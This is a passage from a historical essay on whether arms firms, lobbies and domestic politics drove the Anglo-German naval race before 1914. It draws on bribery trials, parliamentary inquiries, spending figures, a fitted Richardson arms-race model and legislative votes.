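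A year later the same three firms and Armstrong formed a syndicate to buy nickel for the new armour from the French company Le Nickel, the world's only supplier. Vickers also took a half share in Beardmore, a Scottish firm that made armour and built ships. If an Admiralty official invited Vickers and Beardmore to bid against each other, one bidder half owned the other.

These ties made it easier to fix prices but don't prove that the firms did so. The pool still existed in 1908, and the firms later dissolved it (Corker 2016, *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930*). A proper armour cartel would also have had to share out orders and agree what to bid, as Krupp and Dillingen effectively did. If the firms put such agreements in writing, the evidence would be in their correspondence about particular tenders. The nickel syndicate could even have lowered costs,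 because a monopoly supplier can less easily exploit four buyers acting together.

### Officers on the board

Most big British arms firms recruited officers or politicians. Trevor Dawson had been an experimental officer at Woolwich Arsenal before he joined Vickers in 1896. Stuart Rendel, who had been with Armstrong since the 1860s, became an MP in 1880 and was friendly with Gladstone and later Lloyd George. He brought men from the Admiralty and the War Office onto Armstrong's board. In 1913 Armstrong hired Sir Charles Ottley, a former director of naval intelligence who had just served four years as secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that advised the Cabinet on war planning. Hadfield put Admiral Sir Archibald Douglas on his board in 1907 and showed off his naval directors to shareholders at the annual meeting.

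Lloyd-Jones and Lewis argue that firms recruited former officers mainly to cope with uncertainty. A gun works took years to pay for itself, and its owners had to guess what the navy would want. A former officer could tell them how the Admiralty thought, and he knew whom to ask when an approval was late. Douglas helped arrange contracts between Hadfield's company and the Admiralty from 1908 to 1910, and in 1911 he secured one with the Japanese navy.

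A well-connected director did not always bring a firm contracts. In 1906, when Beardmore had just finished an expensive naval yard on the Clyde, the Admiralty asked it to quote only for the hulls of a new class of battleship. The firm had recently appointed to its board the Marquess of Graham, a former private secretary to a Conservative chancellor. That November he wrote privately to Lord Tweedmouth at the Admiralty about the "enormous amount of capital" the company had put into the yard. The Admiralty then allowed Beardmore to bid for engines as well, but the firm won no contracts for engines or heavy guns until orders rose after 1909.

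Graham's letter is unusually clear evidence of lobbying. He wanted Beardmore to compete for ships the government had already decided to build, and he did not ask for more ships. A well-connected director could help a firm win a larger share of the work, but these cases don't show anyone enlarging the whole programme.

### Did the British firms profiteer?

In a 1970 article, the historian Clive Trebilcock set out to revise the "legends" of the British arms industry. His later book on Vickers also defended the firm's management. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, who reject the charge of profiteering, took their figures for Vickers and Armstrong from that book. Between 1908 and 1913, net profits trebled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong.

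Profit growth measured from 1908 can mislead, because that was a poor year for naval work and almost any recovery would look impressive. Government spending on new warships then nearly doubled, from £8.5 million in 1908-09 to £16.1 million in 1913-14. Armstrong's profits rose roughly in line with this spending, as they would if it simply did more work at the same margin. Vickers's profits rose faster, but it also sold to foreign navies and had other businesses, so the increase did not all come from the Admiralty.

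The firms put much of the money back into their works. In early 1911 Armstrong spent £500,000 clearing a 70-acre site for a new naval yard on the Tyne. John Brown paid £100,000 towards widening and deepening the river opposite its shipyard.

The argument that arms firms did not profiteer rests partly on firms that did badly. The Coventry Ordnance Works lost money in each of the four years to 1911. Vickers also had trouble at its Barrow shipyard, where an internal report in 1912 criticised poor discipline and misleading statements about the progress of ships, and a survey the next year found continual breakdowns. The company then set aside £130,777 for new machinery. Trebilcock thought this showed an alert board. Kenneth Warren, who has written histories of Armstrong and Cammell Laird, replied that the state of Barrow undermines the claim that Vickers was better run than Armstrong.

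A badly run firm can lose money while charging too much, so Coventry's losses and the breakdowns at Barrow do not show that the Admiralty paid fair prices. To test that, the price of each contract would have to be compared with what the work cost and the capital the firm had tied up in it. Some of the necessary records exist. Corker has assembled Cammell's profits on armour from 1900 to 1913 and John Brown's costs of making it from 1906 to 1911. These are a much better guide to profiteering than a company's net profits, which mix warships with merchant ships, railway steel and foreign sales. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis are probably right that there was no general profiteering, but their evidence is stronger on how the firms fared than on whether they overcharged.

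### Profiting, lobbying and causing the race

Company records support the claim that the largest firms profited from the race. Total profits clearly rose at Vickers and Armstrong, and the fall in armour prices strongly suggests that Krupp and Dillingen made high profits in the early years. Not every firm that built or armed warships profited from the race.

The records also show that firms lobbied over who would get the work and what the state would pay for it. Friedrich Alfred Krupp went to the Kaiser about prices, Graham wrote to a minister about tenders, and Hadfield's admiral helped to arrange contracts. Directors who wanted a bigger fleet had good reason to say so in private conversation, and Lloyd-Jones and Lewis note that company records rarely mention formal collaboration with officials unless there was a dispute. The lack of a recorded request for a bigger fleet is therefore only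 modest evidence that nobody made one, especially as Krupp's friends had helped to found the German Navy League.

The accounts give little support to the claim that the firms caused the programmes. Krupp was as powerful as ever in 1912, but the number of large ships Germany started each year fell from four to two or three. By then Britain had enough orders but too little capacity. In June 1912 Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge, chief of the Admiralty's new war staff, warned that the country could not make enough gun mountings to build the fleet he thought it needed unless the yards stopped working for foreign navies.

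High prices could have made the fleet smaller. Before the 1912 amendment, Tirpitz privately worried that inflation and the cost of the newest ships were using up his funds. The more Krupp charged for guns, the less Tirpitz had left for hulls. A firm with a monopoly could want both more ships and higher prices, but the Reichstag would spend only a limited amount on the fleet.

A fuller answer for Germany is probably out of reach, because the war destroyed most of the archives of the private shipyards and the navy's other suppliers between 1940 and 1945. When Weir wrote to the Howaldt yard at Kiel, which had built the Kaiserin, it sent him its only surviving record from before 1945, a contract for the battleship Bayern. Historians therefore know the German side mainly through Krupp and the Naval Office. Krupp was the supplier that the navy found hardest to control, and it may be a poor guide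 to the rest. British research has similarly concentrated on Vickers and Armstrong, partly because their papers were available earlier.

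## Trials, speeches and official inquiries into the arms firms

In early November 1912 Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democrat in the Reichstag, received an anonymous packet containing 17 confidential reports and a letter accusing Krupp of persistent bribery. The reports described competitors' prices, designs and trials for various arms orders. In *Krupps „Kornwalzer“*, Bösch (2005) uses court files, newspapers and the firm's archive to reconstruct what followed.

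Liebknecht gave the reports to the war minister instead of publishing them, and the police began intercepting Krupp's post between Berlin and Essen. On 7 February 1913 the authorities arrested Maximilian Brandt, who worked in Krupp's Berlin office, and several military officials. At the firm's headquarters they seized 741 similar reports from the previous three years. The government kept the arrests secret until Liebknecht told the Reichstag about them on 18 April. Because an investigation was already under way, his opponents could not easily dismiss the story.

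### What Brandt bought

Krupp had moved Brandt to Berlin in 1906, when Heinrich Ehrhardt's firm in Düsseldorf was becoming a serious competitor for army orders. Brandt had once worked in the army's artillery offices and knew many of the staff. He took his old comrades out for beer and to the theatre, and lent them money. He paid some of them 10 or 20 marks for a useful piece of news, and up to about 100 marks at Christmas. Krupp paid him 12,000 marks a year, including 3,500 for expenses he did not have to itemise.

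His friends copied price lists for him and showed him official ledgers. From these he wrote several reports a week, which the firm called "Kornwalzer" in its private code. The reports listed competitors' bids, so that Krupp could bid slightly lower. They also covered competitors' delivery problems, the army's reasons for choosing a product and what it would need on mobilisation. Meanwhile Krupp was secretly buying shares in Ehrhardt's company, and by 1909 it held a majority, though the army thought the two suppliers were competing.

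The Spectator (1913) reported that the war minister, Josias von Heeringen, at first argued in defence that only some corporals and a civil servant had taken bribes. His brother was the naval officer who had run the News Office. One of the accused said he had felt that Krupp and the state were one. Krupp called the reports normal business information and said its directors had known of nothing improper. At the trial it added that its competitors did the same and that the army orders concerned made up only 0.15 per cent of its sales.

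Krupp's best argument was that underbidding had saved the state money. The courts accepted this, and it may be true of individual orders. But if Krupp had not known the other bids, it might have had to bid even lower to be sure of winning.

### The verdicts and what the courts left out

In the summer of 1913 a court martial in Berlin convicted seven officers, nearly all of them for taking bribes and revealing military secrets. The sentences ran from three weeks' detention to six months in prison, although the law allowed up to five years. Only three of the men lost their posts. In January 1914 an appeal court shortened some of the sentences.

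Prosecutors had at first also accused Alfred Hugenberg, the chairman of Krupp's board, and several other directors. By the time the civilian trial opened that autumn, the firm's lawyers had reduced the defendants to Brandt and one director, Eccius, who told the court he had forgotten with whom he had discussed the reports. The judges doubted that the management had known nothing, partly because the firm had taken such care to keep the reports secret. They sentenced Brandt to four months, which he had already served, and fined Eccius 1,200 marks for assisting in the bribery.

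In the Reichstag, Liebknecht had called the Krupp affair "a Panama worse than Panama", referring to the French canal company that had bribed ministers, deputies and journalists. The judges and the newspapers argued at length over the comparison. The military court announced with relief that it had found no Panama. This was correct on the evidence before it, because no minister or deputy had taken Krupp's money and the sums were small.

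The judges in the second trial did not want to look further. They cut Liebknecht off when he began to testify that Brandt had dealt with the Naval Office much as he had with the army, and that Krupp bribed foreign newspapers. According to Bösch, investigators had found other reports in Brandt's office marked as coming from the Naval Office. This makes Liebknecht's first claim plausible, but nobody tested it, and all the proven bribery was in the army's offices. Krupp also had less to gain from reading other firms' bids for naval work, because no other German firm made heavy naval guns. Advance knowledge of Tirpitz's plans would still have been worth a good deal.

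The Reichstag majority demanded a parliamentary commission on the arms firms, and the government agreed. Clemens von Delbrück, the interior minister, then privately told other officials that its proceedings must be arranged so that alleged abuses never came up. He refused to let Karl Liebknecht sit on it, the Social Democrats withdrew, and it reached no result. Krupp warned the commission that a change to part-state production would eliminate 100,000 jobs.

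The firm also made the case hard to reopen. It gave Brandt a secret settlement of about 65,000 marks, and its directors asked for the seized reports back so that they could burn them under supervision. The reports have not survived.

### A planted story about France

The second charge in Liebknecht's speech bears more directly on arms races. According to a summary in the British Spectator, he said that some German arms firms worked partly with French capital and French directors, and so promoted armaments in both countries. The Socialist press printed an old letter from the Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken, a maker of small arms and machine guns. The letter gave instructions for getting a widely read French newspaper to announce that France was about to double its machine guns. The firm evidently hoped that the German army would respond by ordering more.

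This is much better evidence for the "merchants of death" theory than anything in the Krupp trials, since the firm was trying to invent a foreign threat. But the letter of instruction concerned the army, and it doesn't show that the German government bought any guns as a result. To show that, someone would have had to find the article and a German official citing it in a request for money.

### The battle cruiser Kongo

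The best-proven case of bribery over a capital ship comes from Japan. In January 1914 Liebknecht defended, in a Berlin court, a former employee of the electrical firm Siemens-Schuckert who had tried to blackmail it with letters showing that it had bribed Japanese naval officers. The judges sentenced him to two years in prison and would not let anyone read the letters aloud. Bösch thinks German courts had learned from the Krupp affair to deal harshly with people who exposed a firm's secrets.

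News of the trial reached Tokyo within days, and opposition politicians raised it in parliament. Japanese investigators then found a larger scheme involving Vickers, which had won the contract for the battle cruiser Kongo in 1910. Vickers paid a commission to its Japanese agent, the trading company Mitsui, and about 400,000 yen reached Vice-Admiral Matsumoto, who had headed the navy's technical department. A court martial sent him to prison for three years. It also convicted a rear-admiral who had taken money from Vickers and others, and a captain who had taken it from Siemens.

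On paper, Vickers had paid an agent's commission, which was normal in foreign trade, and it could say that Mitsui alone was responsible for how the money was used. The convictions leave no doubt that the officers received bribes, but they don't show that Japan bought a battle cruiser because of the bribes. The Japanese navy wanted a modern ship from a British yard, and several yards could have built one.

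The exposure led to a smaller fleet, whereas critics of the arms trade had feared a larger one. Crowds protested in Tokyo, and both houses of parliament voted to cut the naval expansion budget. The houses could not agree on the amount, so the budget failed, and Admiral Yamamoto's cabinet resigned in March 1914.

### Snowden and Tavenner on who owned the shares

In the same month Philip Snowden, a Labour MP, attacked the armour and gun makers in the debate on the British naval estimates. A cable in the United Press Association's *The British Navy* reports that he accused an international ring of arms firms, funded largely with British capital, of organising war scares at home and abroad. Visitors in the public gallery applauded.

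Snowden's evidence came mostly from lists of shareholders. He remarked that one could hardly throw a stone at the opposite benches without hitting a member who held shares in one of the firms, and according to the cable he named both parties. His most pointed example was an MP who had objected when Churchill, by then in charge of the Admiralty, suggested buying armour abroad. The MP had argued that this would break faith with firms that had built expensive plant in expectation of government work. According to Snowden, the MP held debentures (loans to a company that pay fixed interest) in Vickers and was a trustee for the debenture holders of Cammell Laird.

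He also ridiculed ministers for receiving Mulliner at Downing Street in 1909, saying that cabinets did not usually interview "commercial travellers and touts". *Arming All Sides* quotes the line, but Mulliner's visit came after the admirals had already decided.

Lord Charles Beresford had spoken for the other side earlier in the sitting. He admitted that critics like himself "cannot prove our case" without a war and could only raise what other members called scares, but he insisted that foreign navies' actions or Britain's growing duties overseas had justified every one. This was too generous, given how wrong the forecasts of 1909 had been. He was right, though, that Italy and Austria had gone on to build the dreadnoughts that ministers had once dismissed as paper ships. According to Hansard, he also complained that Churchill had cut the money for building and arming ships by £4 million,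 which a ring that controlled the Commons would presumably have prevented.

Three weeks later an MP asked whether the firms' international connections put British designs at risk. The Admiralty replied that its suppliers were British-registered companies whose directors and main shareholders were British. It conceded that some might have foreign branches or build for foreign governments (Hansard, 1914), which was what Snowden had complained about. Vickers, for example, owned a quarter of the torpedo maker Whitehead, whose torpedoes German submarines later fired at British ships, according to Arming All Sides.

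Shareholder lists are reliable evidence of who stood to gain, but not that owning shares influenced votes. Most Unionists wanted a larger navy whether or not they owned shares, and a rich man who believed in the navy might well invest in the firms that supplied it. Snowden would have had a stronger case if he had shown that shareholders voted for more ships than other members of their own party.

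Clyde Tavenner, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, used the same method against the Navy League of the United States in December 1915. The League was founded in 1902, and its listed founders included the banker J. P. Morgan, Charles Schwab of Bethlehem Steel and the Midvale Steel company. Bethlehem and Midvale both made armour. Tavenner concluded that the League was a front for firms that wanted orders.

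The Navy League denied that arms makers controlled it, and sued Henry Ford for libel when he repeated such charges in newspaper advertisements in 1916. Tavenner also had an interest in the matter, because his district included the federal Rock Island Arsenal and he wanted the government to make more of its own weapons. The founders' list proved that arms makers had helped to start the League, much as Krupp's friends had helped to start the German one, but not that they were still directing it thirteen years later.

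In August 1916 Congress approved the largest building programme in the US Navy's history. The war in Europe explains this more easily than the League does. The same act funded a government armour plant. The firms' critics seem to have had more influence over who should make the armour than over how much the navy needed.

### Shearer at Geneva

In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva to limit their smaller warships but failed to reach an agreement. Two years later William Shearer, an American publicist, sued three shipbuilding companies for more than $250,000 in unpaid fees. He said they had hired him to go to Geneva and work against an agreement. President Hoover condemned the arrangement, and a Senate subcommittee questioned Shearer and the companies' executives.

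The executives did not deny paying Shearer, whose fee for Geneva was $25,000. They said they had wanted an observer to report on the talks, but he also fed American journalists material hostile to the British position. Shipbuilders had paid a man who tried to wreck a disarmament conference, the clearest case in these scandals of private money funding opposition to naval limits.

Shearer is much less likely to have succeeded. The British wanted many small cruisers to protect their trade routes, the Americans wanted fewer and bigger ones, and neither delegation would give way. Admirals on both sides held these views without being paid by Shearer's employers. The main evidence for Shearer's influence is his own account, which he had reason to exaggerate because it would strengthen his claim for money.

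Shearer exposed his employers because he had fallen out with them, as others had done before him. Von Metzen, the head of Krupp's Berlin office, almost certainly sent Liebknecht the Krupp reports. Krupp had dismissed him over a secret deal that was to bring him 40,000 marks. Siemens's letters came out through a blackmailer, and Mulliner wrote to *The Times* after losing his job. The documents were mostly genuine, but the informants had chosen which ones to release. Firms that kept their employees content, or paid them off as Krupp later paid off Brandt, are probably missing from the record.

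### The Nye Committee

The US Senate set up a special committee on the munitions industry in April 1934, under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota who wanted to keep the country out of another European war. The committee could compel witnesses to appear and firms to open their files. Over about 18 months it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 people, including J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family. It found, for instance, that the Electric Boat Company and Vickers had divided the world's submarine markets between them.

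The committee's report of February 1936 found that almost every American munitions company it had investigated had at times used favours and commissions that amounted to bribing foreign officials. Although the chairman had set out to expose the industry and had its letters as evidence, the report stated that the evidence did not show that wars had started solely because of munitions makers. It added that leaving such firms free to frighten nations into arming was a danger to peace. Later writers often cite the committee as having proved that arms makers and bankers dragged America into the First World War, but the report did not claim this.

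The executives replied that commissions were customary abroad and that export orders kept skilled men and plant ready for their own government. The senators disagreed about the remedy. Four of the seven wanted the government to own enough works to build all its warships and make its own armour, guns and powder, while three preferred strict regulation. The inquiry ended in early 1936, when Democrats refused it more money because they were angry that Nye had accused the late President Wilson of misleading the Senate about the Allies' secret treaties.

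The committee's files contain a lot of material on how arms firms won contracts, though most of it dates from after 1914 and concerns American companies. The files can show that firms like Vickers were capable of certain methods, but they provide very little evidence of why Britain or Germany ordered a particular ship before the war.

### The Royal Commission and Mulliner's reputation

The British government appointed a Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms in February 1935, under the retired judge Sir John Eldon Bankes. The commission had no power to compel witnesses or seize papers, so it depended on campaigners, who mostly brought published material, and on officials and company directors, who chose what evidence to give.

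The campaigners revived the case of Mulliner as their main British example of a contractor who had started a naval scare. Officials and the firms defended private manufacture as a reserve of skill and plant that the state could not afford to keep idle in peacetime. They had a strong practical interest in defending it, because Britain was starting to rearm and needed the companies.

The commission reported in October 1936. It did not find that private firms had caused the programme of 1909, or the war. It rejected a state monopoly as neither practicable nor desirable, but accepted that the trade needed closer public control, including limits on profits.

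The body's powers were so weak that its finding cannot clear the firms completely. It did not have the German building records to compare with the Admiralty's secret reports, or the minutes in which officials had recorded their distrust of Mulliner. The critics' evidence was no better. Even Newbold, who had planned a larger book on the arms industry with Liebknecht, relied on published sources. He blamed the war on the rivalry of states competing for the world's resources, not on the firms alone.

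The accusation against Mulliner has been remembered longer than the commission's report. In 1979 Lord Noel-Baker, who had published a book against private arms manufacture in 1936, told Parliament that all the politicians of the day had agreed that Mulliner played a very serious part in causing the war. McKenna, one of those politicians, had dismissed Mulliner's charges as absurd.

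## Budgets, votes and elections: measuring domestic pressure and its limits

In January 1914 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, gave the Cabinet figures for the money Britain and Germany had provided for new warships since 1906. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis reprint the figures but label them as millions of pounds. That would mean Britain spent more than £10 billion on ships in a year, so the figures must be in thousands.

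| Year | Britain | Germany | Germany as % of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906-07 | 10,486 | 5,167 | 49 |
| 1907-08 | 8,849 | 5,190 | 59 |
| 1908-09 | 8,521 | 7,795 | 91 |
| 1909-10 | 11,076 | 10,177 | 92 |
| 1910-11 | 14,755 | 11,392 | 77 |
| 1911-12 | 15,148 | 11,710 | 77 |
| 1912-13 | 16,160 | 11,491 | 71 |
| 1913-14 | 16,139 | 11,010 | 68 |
| Total | 101,134 | 73,932 | 73 |

*Money provided for new warships, in thousands of pounds. The last British figure is the amount Parliament voted.*

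The British column adds up to the printed total, but the German entries add up to 73,932, which is 620 less than the printed 74,552. Two swapped digits in one entry cannot explain the gap, because they would change the sum by a multiple of nine. The gap is under 1 per cent of the total and would not alter the pattern, whichever year it belongs to.

German spending rose by half in 1908-09, while British spending fell for the second year running. In two years Germany went from spending half as much as Britain to more than nine-tenths as much. British spending then rose by £2.6 million in 1909-10 and by another £3.7 million in 1910-11. German spending levelled off after that and fell slightly from 1912-13. The gun makers and navy leagues already active in 1907-08 had not stopped British spending from falling.

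Naval spending lagged behind decisions to build, because governments paid for each ship over several years. Much of the German increase of 1908-09 must have gone on ships begun in the two previous programmes, and Britain paid most of the cost of its eight ships of 1909-10 in later years. Higher spending also didn't always buy more ships. Britain started eight dreadnoughts in 1909-10 and only four or five a year after that, yet its spending kept rising. Churchill blamed larger ships, oil fuel, aircraft, wireless, higher wages and materials, and work left over from 1910-12, when building had fallen behind. He was defending a large budget, so he had reason to stress costs he could not control, but the delays were real. By 1914 Britain had received only 21 of the 35 dreadnought-type ships authorised since 1906-07.

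### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair that became famous:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is one country's arms, say Britain's, and y is its rival's, say Germany's. The left side of the first equation is the rate at which Britain's arms grow. The term ky is Britain's reaction to German arms, so a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the growth, because the more a country already spends, the harder it is to spend more. The constant g, which Richardson thought of as grievance, is pressure that does not depend on the size of the rival's forces. The second equation does the same for Germany.

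If the brakes outweigh the reactions (ab is greater than kl), both countries settle at some level of arms. If the reactions are stronger, each increase sets off a bigger one and the race escalates without limit. Richardson did not think governments had to behave this way, and said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

A lobby could enter the first equation in three places. A navy league that wants more ships whatever the Germans are doing raises g. A newspaper or an arms firm that makes each German ship look more frightening raises k. Shipyard jobs lower a, since a minister who cuts the programme has to face the men he puts out of work. Smith notes that other researchers interpret the brake, a, differently, as the speed at which a government moves towards a target or as bureaucratic inertia, and the algebra is the same in each case.

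### The equation applied to the table

The table gives seven yearly changes for each country, just enough to try the equation. If each year's change depends on what both countries spent the year before, the values that fit Britain best by least squares (the smallest total of squared errors) are roughly k = 1.09, a = 0.93 and g = 2.4, with spending in millions of pounds.

In the year before 1909-10, Germany had spent £7.8 million, which gives a reaction of 8.5, and Britain had spent £8.5 million, which gives a brake of 8.0. With the constant added, the equation predicts a British rise of 8.5 − 8.0 + 2.4, or £2.9 million, and the actual rise was £2.6 million. The other years fit about as well, and the equation accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in Britain's yearly changes. With these values, an extra £1 million of German spending every year would eventually raise British spending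 by about £1.2 million a year.

Germany does not fit at all. The best value for its reaction to Britain is about −0.5, so German spending grew less after years when Britain had spent a lot, and the brake also has the wrong sign. German spending seems to have mostly followed the Navy Laws, with Britain reacting to their timetable. The 1908 amendment, passed before Britain's surge began, had already scheduled the 1912 drop from four capital ships a year to two, which makes it less likely that Germany was giving up as Britain pulled away.

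This is decent evidence against the idea that British firms and leagues drove the programme by themselves. But it is weaker than the 95 per cent fit suggests, because an equation with three adjustable numbers can be fitted to seven points rather easily. German spending also rose fairly smoothly until 1911, so anything else that rose in those years, such as public alarm or membership of the British Navy League, might have fitted too. And k can include the effect of lobbying. If the scare of 1909 made Britain respond to German building twice as strongly as it otherwise would have, the equation would show a strong reaction but not its cause.

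The equation also shows why domestic pressure and the rival's fleet are not entirely separate causes. An article in Military Strategy Magazine gives the British Naval Defence Act of 1889 as an example. Britain meant the Act to deter France and Russia, but both raised their naval spending in response, and Britain then increased its own again. If campaigners in London helped to get the Act passed, the French and Russian increases were partly a response to British lobbying. Similarly, Britain would have seen any ships added to the German fleet because of the Naval Office's publicity as a foreign threat.

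### Larger statistical tests

Richardson tested his theory on the military spending of the two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as his equations allow, and he took that as support. Smith points out that the test can't distinguish Richardson's theory from its main competitor, because a military-industrial complex inside each country could produce exactly the same growth without any reaction to other countries. Two countries that were both arming against a third could also produce it. The naval figures are a harder test of the theory than the ones Richardson used, because they stop growing exponentially in about 1910. Total defence spending by the European powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, but armies accounted for most of the increase.

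Choucri and North (1975), in *Nations in conflict*, use linked equations to model how domestic growth and expansion, colliding interests, military competition, alliances and violence reinforced one another among the great powers from 1870 to 1914. They conclude that the resulting spiral leads to war "almost inevitably". The model gives great weight to domestic causes such as population and technology. As populations grow and their technology advances, they demand more resources, which pushes the state abroad, a process Choucri and North call "lateral pressure". The model could reflect the influence of a firm short of gun orders, or a minister facing an election, only indirectly.

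Pearson, Rudd and Baumann (1978), in *Critical Analysis of Two System Level Approaches to the Study of War*, thought the measures hard to interpret. Multiplying population by steel output per head and dividing by land area gives tons of steel per acre, which doesn't obviously measure the demands on a government. They also objected that the model leaves little room for leaders to choose. That seems a serious problem for the naval race, which depended so much on Tirpitz's refusal to compromise and on a divided British Cabinet. Their own statistical work covered ten Asian states from 1950 to 1970, so it can't settle what happened in the North Sea.

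Glaser and Rahman (2015), in *Ex Tridenti Mercatus*, have better naval data. They used the printed registers of the British, French, German and American navies to record where each ship was stationed from the 1870s to the eve of the war. They estimated the four navies' deployments together, since each could be responding to the others. Britain and France matched each other's deployments closely. Over time Germany increasingly replaced France as Britain's main rival, and the competition moved into northern European waters. This is good evidence that navies reacted to each other, but a government can move a battleship to the North Sea without ordering a new one, and domestic interests cared mostly about orders.

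Smith finds little evidence in the wider literature that Richardson equations stay stable over long periods. Even for India and Pakistan, an equation that seemed to fit spending from 1962 to 1997 stopped fitting at about the time both countries acquired nuclear weapons. Results change with the measure of arms, the exchange rate and the other variables in the equation, so a researcher who tries enough combinations can usually find one that supports an existing view. Spending is also an imperfect measure of arms. For example, German armour plate became cheaper, so a mark bought more protection in 1909 than in 1899.

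Direct tests of domestic influence are no more decisive. Eloranta (2017), who studies military spending in 17 states, cites evidence that domestic economic groups and bureaucracies were often fairly successful at "rent seeking", or using politics to win income for themselves. He adds that these groups could push spending down as well as up. Taxpayers are also an interest group, and in both countries they eventually mattered quite a lot.

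### Reichstag majorities and the Centre's price

The Reichstag passed the first Navy Law in 1898 by 212 votes to 139, and the second in 1900 by 201 to 103. Dozens of deputies in the 397-seat chamber did not vote each time. A switch of 37 votes would have defeated the 1898 bill, and the Catholic Centre had nearly a hundred deputies. Tirpitz could overcome Social Democratic opposition to a navy law, but hardly that of a united Centre.

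In return for its support, the Centre mainly demanded limits on taxes. The clause barring higher indirect taxes on goods of mass consumption protected the party's poorer Catholic voters, who would otherwise have paid for the ships through taxes on beer and tobacco. The Centre's support also required cuts to the fleet plan, and in 1900 the Reichstag struck out the extra cruisers for overseas service. Tirpitz regained six of the large cruisers in the 1906 amendment, when his majorities were safer. In 1908 left liberals whose party had opposed the first two laws voted for faster building.

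These bargains fit the pattern of legislators trading support, as in Kehr's account of ships exchanged for grain tariffs. But the Centre, the pivotal party, used its position to make the fleet smaller and to keep its voters from paying for it. Nothing in the votes suggests that it wanted more ships than Tirpitz did. Weir, who read the printed debates, adds that deputies could be persuaded that Germany needed weapons and could argue over large sums, but very rarely understood how the money became ships. Their votes are poor evidence of what they thought about naval strategy in the North Sea, though they are good evidence of what they would pay for.

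### Votes in the American Congress

The best evidence on how economic interests affected naval votes comes from the United States, which began its battleship fleet when it had no German programme to respond to. In 1890 Congress authorised three battleships of about 8,500 tons each. Two Maine politicians, Senator Eugene Hale and Representative Charles Boutelle, steered the bill through.

*The Domestic Politics of World Power* (2018) analyses the roll-call votes on the fleet in the House of Representatives in 1890-91. The votes divided along lines of trade policy more than anything else. Members from states whose industries competed with imports tended to support the battleships, while members from states that depended on exports tended to oppose them, even though exporters had the most trade for a navy to protect. The high tariffs of the 1880s had given the Treasury more money than it needed,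 and a surplus puts a government under pressure to cut taxes. Manufacturers who wanted to keep the tariff therefore had a reason to support spending on expensive ships.

The pattern also fits the wider argument of *Protectionist Empire* (Fordham 2017) that American expansion in 1890-1914, including its battleships, served very different goals from US policy after 1945, which promoted a fairly open world economy.

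Kehr argued that Germany's protectionist landowners voted for ships as part of a bargain. In America no such bargain was necessary, because the same people could want both tariffs and ships.

A study of this kind can show that a member's district predicted his vote, which is the sort of evidence Snowden lacked. It can't show how many ships Congress would have ordered if nobody's constituents had stood to gain, because every member came from a state with some interest at stake. Party discipline makes the method much less useful for the naval race itself, since a British Liberal who voted for the naval estimates was usually voting to keep his government in office.

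### Yard towns and jobs

The British naval industry employed many voters. Lloyd George said in 1915 that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the engineers employed on munitions before the war had worked for the navy. In January 1908 *The Engineer* complained that the royal dockyards could not cope with the upkeep of the fleet and asked the government to lay down dreadnoughts in each of the principal private yards, "in frank imitation" of Germany. This was more than a year before the 1909 scare, and the British programme for 1908 was the smallest of the race. By the spring of 1910 the same paper was reporting that naval work had never been so prominent at John Brown's works or anywhere else on the Clyde.

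The election of January 1910, in which the Unionists promised more ships, gives mixed evidence that naval jobs turned into votes for a bigger navy. The three main royal dockyard towns, Portsmouth, Devonport and Chatham, all replaced Liberal or Labour members with Unionists, including Lord Charles Beresford at Portsmouth. But Barrow, where Vickers had its shipyard, kept its Labour MP, and Newcastle, the home of Armstrong, elected one Liberal and one Labour MP.

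This result counts against the idea that arms firms could deliver votes, because the private yards had gained most from the new orders and their workers had perhaps the strongest reason to want more. The workers may have been satisfied already, since the Liberal government had ordered all eight ships. The swing in the dockyard towns is also hard to attribute to the navy alone. They are all in the south of England, which swung to the Unionists that month while the north mostly did not. Some of Portsmouth's swing was probably about the navy, but some of it would have happened in a town with no naval ties.

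### Who would pay: the two budgets of 1909

In 1909 both governments ran short of money for their fleets and other spending, and both asked the rich for some of it.

Lloyd George had to close a gap of about £16 million. His People's Budget raised income tax and death duties, added a supertax on the largest incomes and taxed land values. Old-age pensions accounted for much of the gap. Spending on new ships rose by £2.6 million that year, according to Churchill's figures, which was about a sixth of the gap. In November the House of Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75. The government called an election, and the Lords let the budget through in the spring of 1910.

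The Liberals lost more than a hundred seats in January 1910 and ended almost level with the Unionists, at about 275 each. They stayed in office with the support of Labour and the Irish Nationalists, and a second election in December changed almost nothing. Neither result can be read as a vote on dreadnoughts, because voters also had to consider the power of the Lords, import duties and Irish self-government. Even the Croydon by-election, held in the middle of the naval scare, had mixed the navy with tariffs. Voters who wanted more ships but disliked the new taxes could not choose a party that rejected both land taxes and import duties.

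The elections did settle the question of money. Bönker thinks the budget suggested that Britain could raise whatever it needed to stay ahead. Revenue from the new taxes grew, and funding for new ships was almost 50 percent higher in 1913-14 than in 1909-10. Navalist pressure doesn't explain the taxes, since the Imperial Maritime League opposed them and the radicals who passed them mostly wanted pensions.

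Germany's government asked the Reichstag for about 500 million marks a year in new revenue, part of it from a wider inheritance tax that would have reached children and widows for the first time. In June 1909 the Conservatives and the Centre defeated the inheritance tax by eight votes. The Reichstag then raised most of the money from goods that ordinary people bought, such as beer, spirits, tobacco and matches, and some from taxes on business. Chancellor Bülow, who had lost his majority, resigned in July.

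Two parties that had made the fleet possible had now shown the limits of their support. The Conservatives, who spoke for landowners, would vote for battleships but not for death duties on estates. The Centre had once made its support conditional on protecting ordinary consumption from taxes, yet it helped to pass a package full of such taxes. This fits Kehr's view that the partners in the bargain meant workers to pay for the fleet. But it also limited how far the programme could grow. If the rich refused to pay and the poor were voting in growing numbers for a party that opposed the fleet, it was hard to see where the next increase would come from.

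### 1912: more Social Democrats and fewer ships

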